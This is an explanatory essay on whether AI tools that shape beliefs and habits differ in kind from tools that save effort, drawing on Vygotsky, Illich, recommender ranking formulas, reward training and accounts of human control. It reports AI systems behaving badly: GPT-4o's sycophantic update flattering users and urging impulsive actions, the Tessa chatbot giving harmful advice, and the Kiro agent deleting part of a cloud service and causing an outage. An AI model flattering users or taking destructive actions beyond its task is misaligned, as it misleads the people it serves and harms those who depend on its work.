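# Whether AI tools that shape thought and behaviour differ in kind from tools that save effort, and how people lose control of them

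## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots, social media feeds and AI writing assistants are now part of much everyday work and private life. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can do routine work, such as putting all the dates in a spreadsheet into one format. It can also reply to a person who describes a bad year with a partner and asks whether to leave. The spreadsheet user knew beforehand what a good result would look like and got it sooner, but the person asking about their partner did not yet know what to do, and the reply may become part of how they decide.

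Both uses are common. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey in the United States, 29% of those asked had used AI for help with work-related tasks and 25% for advice on a personal matter. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a study of 1.5 million conversations, classed 49% of messages as "Asking", where people want information or advice, and 40% as "Doing", such as drafting or programming. Questions about relationships account for a small share of use. The newsletter post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by one of the study's researchers, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. These made up about 6% of some 639,000 conversations, and 12% of them, or roughly 4,500, concerned relationships.

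OpenAI wants ChatGPT to handle the two requests differently. According to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", the chatbot should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The policy may reflect only the higher stakes, so it does not settle whether the two sorts of help differ in kind.

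Arguments about these tools often involve two separate claims. The first is that changing what people believe, want or can do is a different kind of effect from saving them time. An efficiency tool reduces the time, cost or effort of reaching an aim the user already has. A mind-shaping tool changes the user's beliefs, preferences, skills or habits, whether or not anyone intended it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky made a similar distinction earlier, between tools that change external objects and tools that act on a mind. These labels are provisional, because one chatbot can fit both and a tool that saves time for years may also change its user's skills. A sceptic can therefore reply that all tools differ only in degree.

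The second claim is that people can lose control over such tools even when the off switch works. "Loss of control" usually refers to an AI system that people can no longer constrain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and argues that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining control. Facebook has something close to an off switch, a feed that shows only accounts the user follows, newest first, with no recommended posts (Meta, *Facebook Feed AI system*). That setting helps only people who want to use it. If months of recommended posts had changed what someone wants to look at, they would have no wish to use the setting even though it still worked.

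Neither claim implies the other. A language course changes its students' skills, which is why they enrolled, and they remain in control. A firm that lets software plan its deliveries may become unable to meet its own goals even though nobody there has changed what they believe or want.

Handing over a decision does not always mean losing control either. Perkins, in *Person-plus*, a 1993 chapter on how people think with the help of notes, instruments and colleagues, gives the example of assembling a stereo, where it is best to follow the directions if they are clear. For Perkins, a good outcome depends on how sound the support is and on whether learners eventually get the chance to develop the decision-making skills they need. The chapter also describes mixed cases. A computer menu leaves the choice to the user but arranges the options in advance. A chatbot that lists reasons for staying with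 a partner and for leaving does something similar, even if it recommends neither.

A common reply to both claims is the neutral-tool view, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that what matters is how people use it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the example of a knife, which can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, states the strictest version: necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute it. Miller and Heyndels both reject the neutral-tool view. Miller adds that philosophers of technology widely reject it too, though it remains a platitude among developers and the general public. People now tend to qualify the view. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), for example, calls technology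 morally neutral "in theory" but describes AI tools as "not necessarily morally neutral". The view is about moral value, so a person can hold it and still accept that some tools change minds, as books do. Its weak point with chatbots is the claim that what matters is how people use them. Two people can type the same question into two chatbots, with the same purpose, and receive different advice because the developers trained the models differently.

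### How the systems produce their output

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes the process in four steps. The system gathers a portion of the public posts on Facebook, leaving out those that break the company's rules. It takes in signals about them, such as how the user has engaged with similar posts. Models then predict which posts the user will find most relevant and valuable, and the system places those higher in the feed. For the video tab, *Facebook Video AI system* describes an extra stage in which a lightweight model first narrows the pool to about 1,000 videos. "Valuable" has a fairly narrow meaning here, since Meta says the signals behind the main feed help select the content "you're most likely to engage with".

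The social network X publishes the code for its "For You" feed, which combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere on the platform. A neural network estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those estimates:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

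Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A more argumentative post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X has removed its hand-written ranking features and that the model relies on each user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions. Each new response becomes part of that history, which the model uses for later predictions.

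A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains it further. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' system rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

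One of those signals can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply. OpenAI added such a signal in an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its early assessment, several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not isolate the ratings as the cause. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

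An AI writing assistant works inside the document. It reads what the user has written, predicts the next words or the next change, and offers this as a suggestion the user can accept or ignore. Coding assistants work the same way. GitHub says a model in its Copilot assistant predicts the next logical edit from the existing code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how a similar assistant in the code editor Cursor learns from the suggestions its users accept and reject.

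In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns the model a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is greater than 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion. Cursor's model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

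Clicks, thumbs-ups and accepted suggestions record how a user responded to the system's output, but not what the user wanted beforehand. If a programmer accepts a line of code they were about to type anyway, the tool has saved them effort. If they accept a different line because it looks good enough, the tool has changed what they wrote. The simplified reward is 0.75 in both cases, so training on acceptance alone cannot distinguish them.

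### Effects with and effects of a tool

Research on computers in education offers a way to separate some of these effects. It distinguishes effects with a tool, which are changes in performance while the tool is in use, from effects of a tool, which are changes that stay with the person when the tool is gone. Salomon (1990) drew this distinction for computers in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, but it is now usually credited to Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*.

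A calculator illustrates the difference between an effect with a tool and an effect of it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) notes that the user of a calculator still has to know which numbers are needed, which operation to apply and how to work the machine. The user no longer does the adding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop assistant gets 20 sums right in ten minutes unaided and 60 with a calculator. The effect with the calculator is a gain of 40 sums. After the assistant has used the calculator daily for a year, a researcher takes it away and repeats the test. If the assistant now gets 14 right, while otherwise similar colleagues who never used a calculator still get 20, the effect of the calculator is a loss of 6 sums.

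That effect could also be zero. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* takes roughly this position on calculators, holding that adults keep their mathematical skills and get through numerical work faster. The position does not cover a child who gets a calculator before learning to add. The effect could even be a gain, and Salomon discussed two ways this might happen. A program can stretch a skill by making new demands on it, or the user can internalise a procedure and later carry it out without the machine. *Partners in Cognition* argues that computers improve intellectual performance most when the user is consciously engaged in the partnership.

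Saving time is an effect *with* a tool. If some tools shape minds, the evidence should appear among the effects *of* using them. This line of research dealt mainly with thinking skills, so the same test has to extend to beliefs, preferences and habits. Someone who comes away from a chat convinced that their partner is at fault still believes it after closing the app, even though their skills haven't changed.

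### What each type of evidence can establish

The evidence on the two claims takes seven forms:

- An argument can establish what follows from a definition or a set of premises, but not how often anything happens.
- A formal model, which works out the consequences of mathematical assumptions, can establish that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it would operate.
- A comparison of groups can establish that people who have a tool differ from people who do not, and it points to the tool as the cause only if the groups were alike to begin with.
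- A laboratory experiment, in which researchers decide at random who gets the tool, can establish that the tool caused a change on a particular task, usually over a short time.
- A field trial can establish cause in the same way in people's ordinary lives, for the population and the period it covered.
- A usage record can establish what people asked for and what the system replied, but, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own transcripts, not whether the exchange changed anyone's mind.
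- A case report can establish that something happened at least once, and it leaves open how common the event is and often whether the tool caused it.

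## Arguments for and against a difference in kind

Vygotsky (1930), in the talk *The Instrumental Method in Psychology*, argued that tools come in two kinds. People use technical devices on nature, and they use other artificial devices to manage their own thinking. He called the second kind psychological tools, by analogy with the first. His examples include language, counting systems, algebra, writing, works of art, diagrams and maps. He warned that the analogy is limited, because the two kinds play a similar role in what a person does but need not be alike in any other way.

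### Vygotsky's knot

A technical tool comes between a person and an external object to change that object, as a saw changes a plank. A psychological tool also comes between a person and a task, but it influences a mind or someone's behaviour and "changes nothing in the object".

Vygotsky's example is a knot in a handkerchief. Suppose a man has to post a letter when he leaves work. Without help, leaving the building (A) has to remind him of the letter (B), an association Vygotsky would write as A→B. If he ties a knot in his handkerchief, two associations replace that one. He reaches into his pocket on his way out and finds the knot (A→X), and the knot reminds him of the letter (X→B). The knot changes only what the man thinks of, not the letter or the postbox.

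Vygotsky held that A→X and X→B are ordinary associations of the same sort as A→B, and that a scientist could break the whole act down into such links with nothing left over. The man has arranged them on purpose, which is the new element. So the difference in kind that Vygotsky claimed is a difference in function. He says that a thing becomes a psychological tool through its use, so the knot in the handkerchief is a reminder only to the man who tied it. This makes it hard to sort products into two groups, because the same chatbot can work on a file by tidying a spreadsheet and on a person by giving advice about a relationship.

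According to Vygotsky, inserting a tool has three consequences. The person needs new functions to use and control the tool, some natural processes become unnecessary because the tool does their work, and the remaining mental processes change, including in their intensity, duration and order. The man with the handkerchief has to tie the knot and check his pocket, but he no longer has to keep the letter in mind all afternoon, and he now remembers it at the door. Someone who asks a chatbot about their relationship has to describe it well and judge the reply. They may stop listing the reasons for themselves, and they may read a recommendation before they have formed their own view. Looking for reasons after reading a verdict is a different activity from weighing reasons to reach one. But Vygotsky adds that technical tools reorganise physical work in the same way, so this reorganisation cannot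 distinguish his two kinds of tool.

He thought this was good because people use psychological tools to master themselves "from the outside", and learning to use one raises the mental function it serves to a higher level. Such tools also let everyone benefit from the work of geniuses, as the history of mathematics shows. But his definition also allows less benign uses, because the mental processes that a tool is meant to master can be "one's own or someone else's".

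In the handkerchief example, the same man chooses the aim, ties the knot and later reads it. A social media feed divides these roles between the user and the company. Let A be a dull moment on a bus, X the ranked posts and B whatever the passenger does next. The passenger opens the app to relieve their own boredom, which is an ordinary use of a psychological tool. But the company's system selected X because its model predicted a like, a reply or some other response, so the company is also using the feed on the passenger. The two aims may coincide, since the passenger wants amusement and a good prediction supplies it, but they may also diverge. Vygotsky's definition covers both uses equally.

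In *Just a metatool?*, Dron argues that Amazon's search serves mainly to push products that Amazon would like people to buy: "If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's, not ours." Dron contrasts this with a search for a file on one's own computer, where a failure to find the file means that the tool has malfunctioned. The claim about Amazon's motives is Dron's inference, but the contrast is useful because the person looking for a file can tell whether the search has worked, whereas a shop may count a search as a success when the customer buys something they were not looking for.

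A company can also change X after people have come to rely on it, whereas a knot tied as a reminder keeps the meaning its owner gave it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, changed the advice people received without any of them asking for a change. In a feed, X also depends on the user's earlier clicks, which are past instances of B, so a diagram of a feed needs an arrow from B back to X that Vygotsky's diagram doesn't have.

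A tuned tool need not be harmful. In his talk, Vygotsky treats education as a deliberate restructuring of a child's behaviour, and pupils rarely choose the curriculum. But a tuned tool may mainly serve someone else's purposes, even when a person picks it up for their own. Vygotsky's optimism assumes that the user masters the tool.

### From convivial tools to systems

Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and critic of schools, hospitals and transport systems, judged tools by how far they serve purposes their users choose. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) applied the word "tool" to anything people design rationally, from brooms and motors to factories and school systems. He called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. People need no certificate to use such a tool, and its existence does not oblige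 them to use it. Industrial tools deny people this freedom and allow their designers to "determine the meaning and expectations of others".

Illich's example of a large-scale convivial tool is the telephone. It depends on advanced engineering and central administration, yet anybody with a coin could call whomever they chose and say what they liked. A chatbot does well on most of the same tests, since it requires no licence and accepts almost any request. But its developer shapes every reply through training, whereas a telephone company does not compose what the other person says. In that respect a chatbot is closer to television, which Illich describes as letting very few people define what viewers may see.

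Illich's 1973 book supports placing his two types of tool on a scale more than dividing them into kinds. He wrote that people cannot use his criteria to exclude every tool that meets them, and that even television could have a place in a convivial society. He cared about the balance between tools that help people pursue their own goals and tools that "create the specific demands they are specialized to satisfy". A feed that made its users want more of what it supplies would fit the second description, but it takes experiments to find out whether any does.

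In the 1980s Illich drew a sharper distinction between tools, which are separate from their users, and systems, which include them. David Cayley, who interviewed him at length, explains the change in an essay that appears on P2P Foundation's *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*: "One uses a hammer but joins a network." This distinction undermined Illich's earlier proposals, which had asked citizens to stand back from their institutions, judge whether they worked and limit the ones that did not. For example, he had wanted to take away schools' legal right to make attendance compulsory. If people are parts of a system, they cannot stand outside it to make such a judgement.

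According to Robert (2023), in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking*, Illich held that the age of tools began in the 12th century, when scholastic philosophers began to treat the instrument as a distinct type of cause, and ended between about 1970 and 1980. The philosopher Martin Fortier disputed Illich's account of the distance between tool and user, and thought the larger claims could be refuted for lack of evidence. Robert, who is sympathetic to Illich, reports that many of Illich's readers and friends fall into an embarrassed silence when asked about these claims. Cayley also calls Illich's account of the age of systems partial and sometimes caricatured. The dates make the argument hard to use against AI in particular, because if the age of tools ended by 1980, a calculator today belongs to the age of systems as much as a chatbot does.

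### AI as an environment

Michael Sacasas's newsletter essay *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026) applies Illich's later work to AI. Sacasas argues that, unlike a tool, which a person can pick up and put down, AI is an environment that absorbs the people in it. He disputes the advice that all will be well if people use AI wisely. In his view, careful use gives no protection, and being confident that one is careful probably makes things worse.

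Sacasas draws on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who called it "the numb stance of the technological idiot" to believe that what counts is how people use a medium. McLuhan compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog, because people attend to the content while the medium changes their habits of perception. Applied to chatbots, this would mean that checking each answer for mistakes does not reduce the main effect, which comes from getting answers from a chatbot at all.

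McLuhan was writing about all media, which limits how useful his argument is for distinguishing AI from other tools. If print, telephones and television all reshape their users, then AI does too, but it is not a special case, and hardly any tool merely saves effort. His claim that content barely matters is easier to check, because researchers can keep the medium the same and vary the content. If two versions of one feed changed their users in different ways, the difference in content would have to be part of the cause.

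The evidence in the essay is thin, as Sacasas acknowledges. One reader, who works at a company of 600,000 people, reported that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist noticed subtle shifts in their own judgement. Both may be right, but neither had a comparison group, and teams can become cautious for many reasons.

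"Cannot be put down" also covers three different situations. A person may be unable to stop using AI, may stop but keep a belief it gave them, or may never use it but still be surrounded by colleagues and schools that do. Sacasas's word "environment" fits the last of these best. The essay also quotes the critic Charley Johnson, who argues that a user can reject every suggestion and still reach a conclusion they would not have reached alone. In Johnson's view, asking the chatbot to argue the other side does not help, because the chatbot frames that side too. Johnson's argument seems plausible, but people also talk to friends partly to reach conclusions they would not have reached alone.

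Boyd raises a more tentative version of the worry in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics. Boyd quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who compared AI glasses to contact lenses and predicted that people without AI glasses would be at a cognitive disadvantage. Boyd asks whether taking off the glasses would always be a loss, as taking out corrective lenses is. Boyd also endorses the idea that a technology can become a "second nature" once a whole culture adopts it, with habits so deep that people hardly notice them. The historical example is the shift from speech to writing, though how far literacy changes thinking is an empirical question.

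Boyd then offers what may be the best argument on the other side. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and Boyd compares AI to an e-bike, which can take its rider farther or let the rider coast. Robert's model of a convivial tool is the ordinary bicycle, and his model of an industrial one is the motorcar, even though both grew out of the same mechanical innovations. An e-bike falls between them, and how much exercise it gives depends on how hard the rider pedals. If AI is like that, care does matter, and the same product can strengthen one user and weaken another.

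### What "not neutral" means in *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, brought this argument to a much larger audience. Leo writes that technology is not neutral because it "takes on the characteristics" of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Readers disagree about whether this rejects or repeats the idea that AI is a mere tool.

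The writer Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas quotes with approval, thinks Leo repeats the view that technology is neutral when he describes AI in his encyclical as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". People who call technology neutral, Barba-Kay argues, mean that it can serve good or ill and that the choice is ours. He thinks the word "tool" suggests a limited set of uses, whereas AI has as many uses as language does and, like a drug, changes the conditions under which people choose.

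The Catholic Herald (2026) reads Leo in much the same way and does not object. It says that for the Pope, AI and other technologies are always just tools, which people must direct to the good of the soul and not make ends in themselves. *La IA no es neutral* (Navarro Mendizabal, 2026) reads the encyclical instead as opposing a merely instrumental view of AI. The essay *Magnifica Humanitas and Problems with AI* also defends Leo's wording, on the grounds that the human heart is not neutral, so technology, as an extension and expression of the heart, cannot be neutral either. It cites the media critic Neil Postman, who held that every tool has a built-in ideological bias and that one significant change in technology changes everything around it.

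In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI is not neutral because it reflects the values and interests of those who finance and regulate it. His remedies include antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI that extends what people can do instead of replacing them. On June 25, Welch (2026) reported in *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* that Pope Leo had again called on AI developers to act responsibly.

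Barba-Kay's criticism is only partly fair. Leo's sentence would amount to the neutral-tool view if he had mentioned only users, but he also mentions the people who devise and finance technology. Someone who believes that developers build their values into a chatbot has already rejected the strict version of that view. Barba-Kay is right, however, that Leo's sentence leaves out the possibility that using AI changes people whatever its makers and users intend. The idea of a mind-shaping tool depends on that possibility. A biased calculator that always rounded in the bank's favour would not be neutral, but it might leave its users' minds as they were.

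### The case for calling AI a tool

Margaryan (2025) gives the most direct defence of the word "tool" in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. The essay responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate itself and reflect on itself, and that machines cannot currently do this. Margaryan also considers the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misleading, because real collaboration needs partners of similar status. Describing AI as a competitor, in Margaryan's view, takes agency away from people and assigns it to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control the machines. Margaryan prefers "tool" because it makes clear that people are the ones acting, for their own purposes.

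Margaryan's argument has some merit, because people who describe a chatbot as a partner with views of its own may forget that a company trained it. But most of the argument is about what machines are, while the dispute over mind-shaping tools is about how they affect people. A knot tied as a reminder has no intentions, but it still changes how its owner remembers. Someone could agree with Margaryan about agency and still count chatbots among Vygotsky's psychological tools. Margaryan also accepts that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, in ways that harm their autonomy and relationships. Margaryan writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", but people can hold that aim without knowing whether they have achieved it.

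Dron, by contrast, argues that generative AI is not a tool, based on who does the work. Dron defines a tool as an object that someone uses for a purpose, that extends what they can do, and with which they perform an organised action that changes something else. A dish sponge fits this definition, but Dron calls a dishwasher an appliance because its maker's organisation of the action has entirely replaced the user's. With generative AI, Dron considers the prompt to be the tool and compares the AI to a sheepdog, which does its own work in response to the shepherd's commands. Dron proposes the name "metatool" for something that uses tools on our behalf, but is unsure about much of this account.

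Dron's practical worry is that people who call AI a tool will overrate their own part in the result. They may well do so, but how much a machine does by itself is separate from how much it changes its user. A dishwasher does nearly all the work without changing how its owner thinks, while a printed diary does nothing by itself but may change how a person thinks if they write in it every night for ten years.

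Another objection is that critics talk about technology as if it acted by itself. In a 2010 article that Sacasas quotes in a footnote, the historian Leo Marx wrote that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". He argued that people have come to treat it as an independent force in history, which spares them hard decisions and leaves them feeling politically powerless. On this view, "AI is changing how we think" is misleading because it leaves out the people who chose the training signals and the managers who told their staff to use the product. Sacasas disagrees with Marx about how much agency objects have, but accepts that the word "technology" can hide who is responsible.

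Marx's advice improves almost any claim about AI, since it makes the speaker say who did what. But it does not show that the effects are unreal, because many people's decisions can together produce an effect that none of them intended. Lead pipes poisoned people although no one built them for that purpose, and OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

Perhaps the hardest objection to a difference in kind comes from Vygotsky himself. Borrowing from Karl Marx, he says that a person who works on external nature and changes it "also changes his own nature". A carpenter who saws planks for twenty years also acquires a steady hand, a good eye for timber and probably some patience. The saw is a technical tool by Vygotsky's definition, because its purpose is to change wood. It is also a mind-shaping tool in the sense that applies to AI, which includes changes nobody intended. Vygotsky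 therefore classifies tools by what people use them on, which does not predict which ones will have lasting effects on the user. It would take a further argument to show that AI writing assistants shape minds and saws do not.

### Five criteria and six tools

The dispute suggests five possible criteria for drawing the line. The first, from Vygotsky, is what the tool acts on. The second, from the idea of an efficiency tool, is whether the user's aims stay fixed. The third, from Illich and Dron, is who sets the tool's target, meaning the result it is meant to produce. The fourth, suggested by the arrow from B back to X, is whether the tool adapts to its user. The fifth, from Sacasas, is whether people can put the tool down. The table applies these criteria to the typical use of six tools. A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company offers for friendship or romance and that a user may talk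 to every day.

| Tool | What does it act on? | Do the user's aims stay fixed? | Who sets its target? | Does it adapt to the user? | Can the user put it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A sum, and so what the user believes the answer is | Yes | The user | No | Yes, if they can still do sums |
| Paper map | The user's knowledge of a place | Usually | The user picks the destination, the mapmaker what to show | No | Yes |
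| Satellite navigation | The driver's next turn | Usually | The driver picks the destination, the company how to choose routes | To position more than to the person | Yes, if they can still find the way |
| Coding assistant | The code, and the programmer's choices about it | The main aim usually does, the details may not | The programmer sets the task, the company trains the suggestions | To the code at hand, and to users as a group | Yes, unless the job or lost skill prevents it |
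| Social media feed | What the user sees and attends to | Often there is no definite aim | Mostly the company | Yes, from the user's own history | Yes, but friends and news may stay on it |
| Companion chatbot | The user's feelings and beliefs | They may well change | The company, with some choices by the user | Yes, from the conversation | Yes, but attachment may make it hard |

A calculator and a companion chatbot differ widely on almost every criterion, which makes the idea of two kinds attractive. However, the four tools between them do not clearly belong to either kind.

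Classifying tools by whether they act on the mind or on external objects groups harmless tools with worrying ones and may miss some that erode skills. Vygotsky listed maps and counting systems as psychological tools, which puts a paper map in the same group as a companion chatbot. A calculator may belong there too, since when a cashier uses one to add up a bill, only the cashier's belief about the total changes. A coding assistant, however, looks like a technical tool because it changes a file, which is an external object, even if its user slowly forgets how to program.

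Whether a tool leaves its user's aims fixed seems a better test, since saving effort presupposes an aim. Yet a walker who notices a lake on a map and decides to go there has changed aims, and few people would say that the map had shaped their mind in any interesting sense. A tool can also affect someone's mind without changing their aims. The shop assistant whose arithmetic got worse after a year with a calculator wanted correct totals all along, and satellite navigation might similarly affect a driver's sense of direction while the destination stays the same. Whether the walker's aims changed is also open to interpretation, because economists who hold that tastes are stable would say that the walker always liked lakes and only learned where one was.

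Asking whether someone else sets the target does separate the calculator from the feed, but this test fails for a language student who writes their own flashcards. The student sets the target, which is to change their own mind, so the cards are mind-shaping tools with no outsider involved. A paper map is also a problem for the test, since the mapmaker decides which footpaths the walker will know about. Dron's own use of ChatGPT falls in between. Dron told it to take an upbeat and encouraging tone and likes the result, but fears the habits of thinking that may follow. Dron chose the tone and OpenAI decides which personas are possible, but neither fact determines how a year of encouragement will affect Dron's thinking.

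Many AI systems differ most from the tools on Vygotsky's list in that they adapt to their users. A map shows every walker the same lake, while a feed can adjust to the subjects each user stops at. But adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for shaping a mind. A spellchecker that stores its owner's surname has adapted, with little effect on the owner. A printed pamphlet can convert its reader with identical text in every copy, and a person who reads Facebook's chronological feed for two hours a day may change even though it does not rank posts by predicted interest. Adaptation does let a system identify which approach works on a particular person, but people constantly do this to one another too.

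How hard a tool is to give up is a better measure of dependence than of whether the tool shapes thought. Corrective lenses are hard to give up, but hardly anyone thinks they alter the wearer's beliefs. A reader can easily put down the pamphlet and still keep the new belief. Dependence can also arise from what other people do. Illich saw that people without cars could not get to planes, and people without plane tickets could not get to convention hotels. A programmer whose employer expects the output of someone with a coding assistant is in a similar position on the first morning, before using the assistant could have changed the programmer's skills.

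Combining criteria works better than using them singly. A tool could be called mind-shaping in the strong sense if someone other than the user mostly sets its target and it adapts to each user's responses. By that definition the feed and the companion chatbot qualify, the calculator and the map do not, and the coding assistant is a partial case. This is a real difference in how the tools work, and knots and notebooks have nothing like it. But the pamphlet, the flashcards and perhaps the calculator can also change the person who uses them, although they fail the test, so it does not separate tools that shape minds from tools that leave them alone. Nor does it separate bad tools from good ones, since parents pay private tutors to largely decide what the lessons are for and adjust to the pupil's responses.

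## What control means when the tool changes its user

A private tutor changes what a pupil knows and perhaps what the pupil enjoys, yet few people would say that the family has lost control of the tutor. Judging when people lose control of a tool that changes them requires an account of control. One account defines control by whether people reach their goals. Another, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, defines it by whether a machine responds to human reasons. Both accounts are clear while the user's goals and reasons stay the same, but they are harder to apply when the tool changes those goals and reasons.

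### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who sets out to win the lottery and succeeds still has no control over that goal, because they were relying on luck. Control depends on whether people can do what they want to do, so power over crops or machines is not enough. A farmer with an excellent harvest, for example, will still go hungry if they cannot cook.

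Control in this sense has four requirements. One is that people can set goals and also change or drop them. A runner who injures a knee while following a marathon plan from an AI coach can stay in control by switching to swimming. If the runner keeps following the plan until the knee gives out, they lose some control, because they have sacrificed the larger goal of staying healthy to a smaller one. AI can also help people reset a goal in time, as when navigation software detects a closed road and offers the driver another route.

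People also need a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which they observe the results of each action before taking the next. If false information enters the loop, even a person with good judgment and willpower will carry out the wrong plan. Chin and colleagues give the example of Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, which reportedly gave harmful advice in 2023. A person trying to recover could have followed the advice carefully and moved further from recovery, although there were no reports of physical harm.

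The loop needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it meets. Chin and colleagues take this from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system's range of responses must match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater can fail in a blizzard because it is too weak, or because its owner has set it to stay below full power. A traveller who relies on a translation app can order dinner and buy a train ticket, but may be helpless in a hospital with no signal.

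The remaining requirement is that smaller goals serve the larger ones. Two goals are aligned if working towards one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. Someone who wants to speak Spanish may use an app that rewards a streak of daily lessons. If they start choosing the easiest lesson each night to keep the streak, keeping it no longer serves their goal of speaking Spanish.

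Chin and colleagues define control using a function f(g, s), which equals "yes" when a goal g is plausible and a system s can reliably achieve it. A person is in control of g if they have access to some s for which f(g, s) = yes. By this definition, the learner is in control of completing a 300-day run of lessons but may not be in control of having a conversation in Spanish, even though the lessons were meant to lead to one.

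Control also depends on whose goals are in question. A delivery driver who steals a truckload of parcels controls what happens that day, but the delivery company does not. Similarly, a video platform may reliably reach its target for viewing time while a user repeatedly fails to get to bed by eleven.

In both cases someone gains the control that another person loses, but people can also lose control without anyone gaining it. Suppose a shop owner who used to read 40 job applications carefully now receives 900, most of them written with AI. The owner can no longer choose staff well, even though no AI system is choosing them. Chin and colleagues also describe an AI agent called Kiro that inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers who depended on the service lost control of some of their goals that day,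 but Kiro did not gain that control.

Chin and colleagues use a hierarchy of goals, with daily tasks at the bottom and ideals at the top, to deal with tools that change what people want. In their example, recommended content gradually radicalises a person. This person may still want a fair and peaceful society but now pursue it by means that make it less likely. They count this as a loss of control, even if the person achieves all the new lower-level goals.

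This works only while a higher ideal stays fixed. If the ideal of a peaceful society changes as well, the new goals fit together again, and the person may set and reach them without difficulty. The account also cannot treat every change of goal as a failure, because it requires people to be able to change their goals. Chin and colleagues see part of the problem. They write that such drift feels to the person like a change in their authentic preferences, and they recommend writing down one's goals before using AI extensively and reviewing them at intervals without its help.

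### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in arguments about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The most influential philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), argues that having a person present is not enough, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

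A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not the humidity. Whether a system meets the condition depends on how it would respond if the reasons or facts were different. For example, a meal planner tracks its user's reasons if it would drop peanuts when told of an allergy and drop meat if the user became a vegetarian.

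Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

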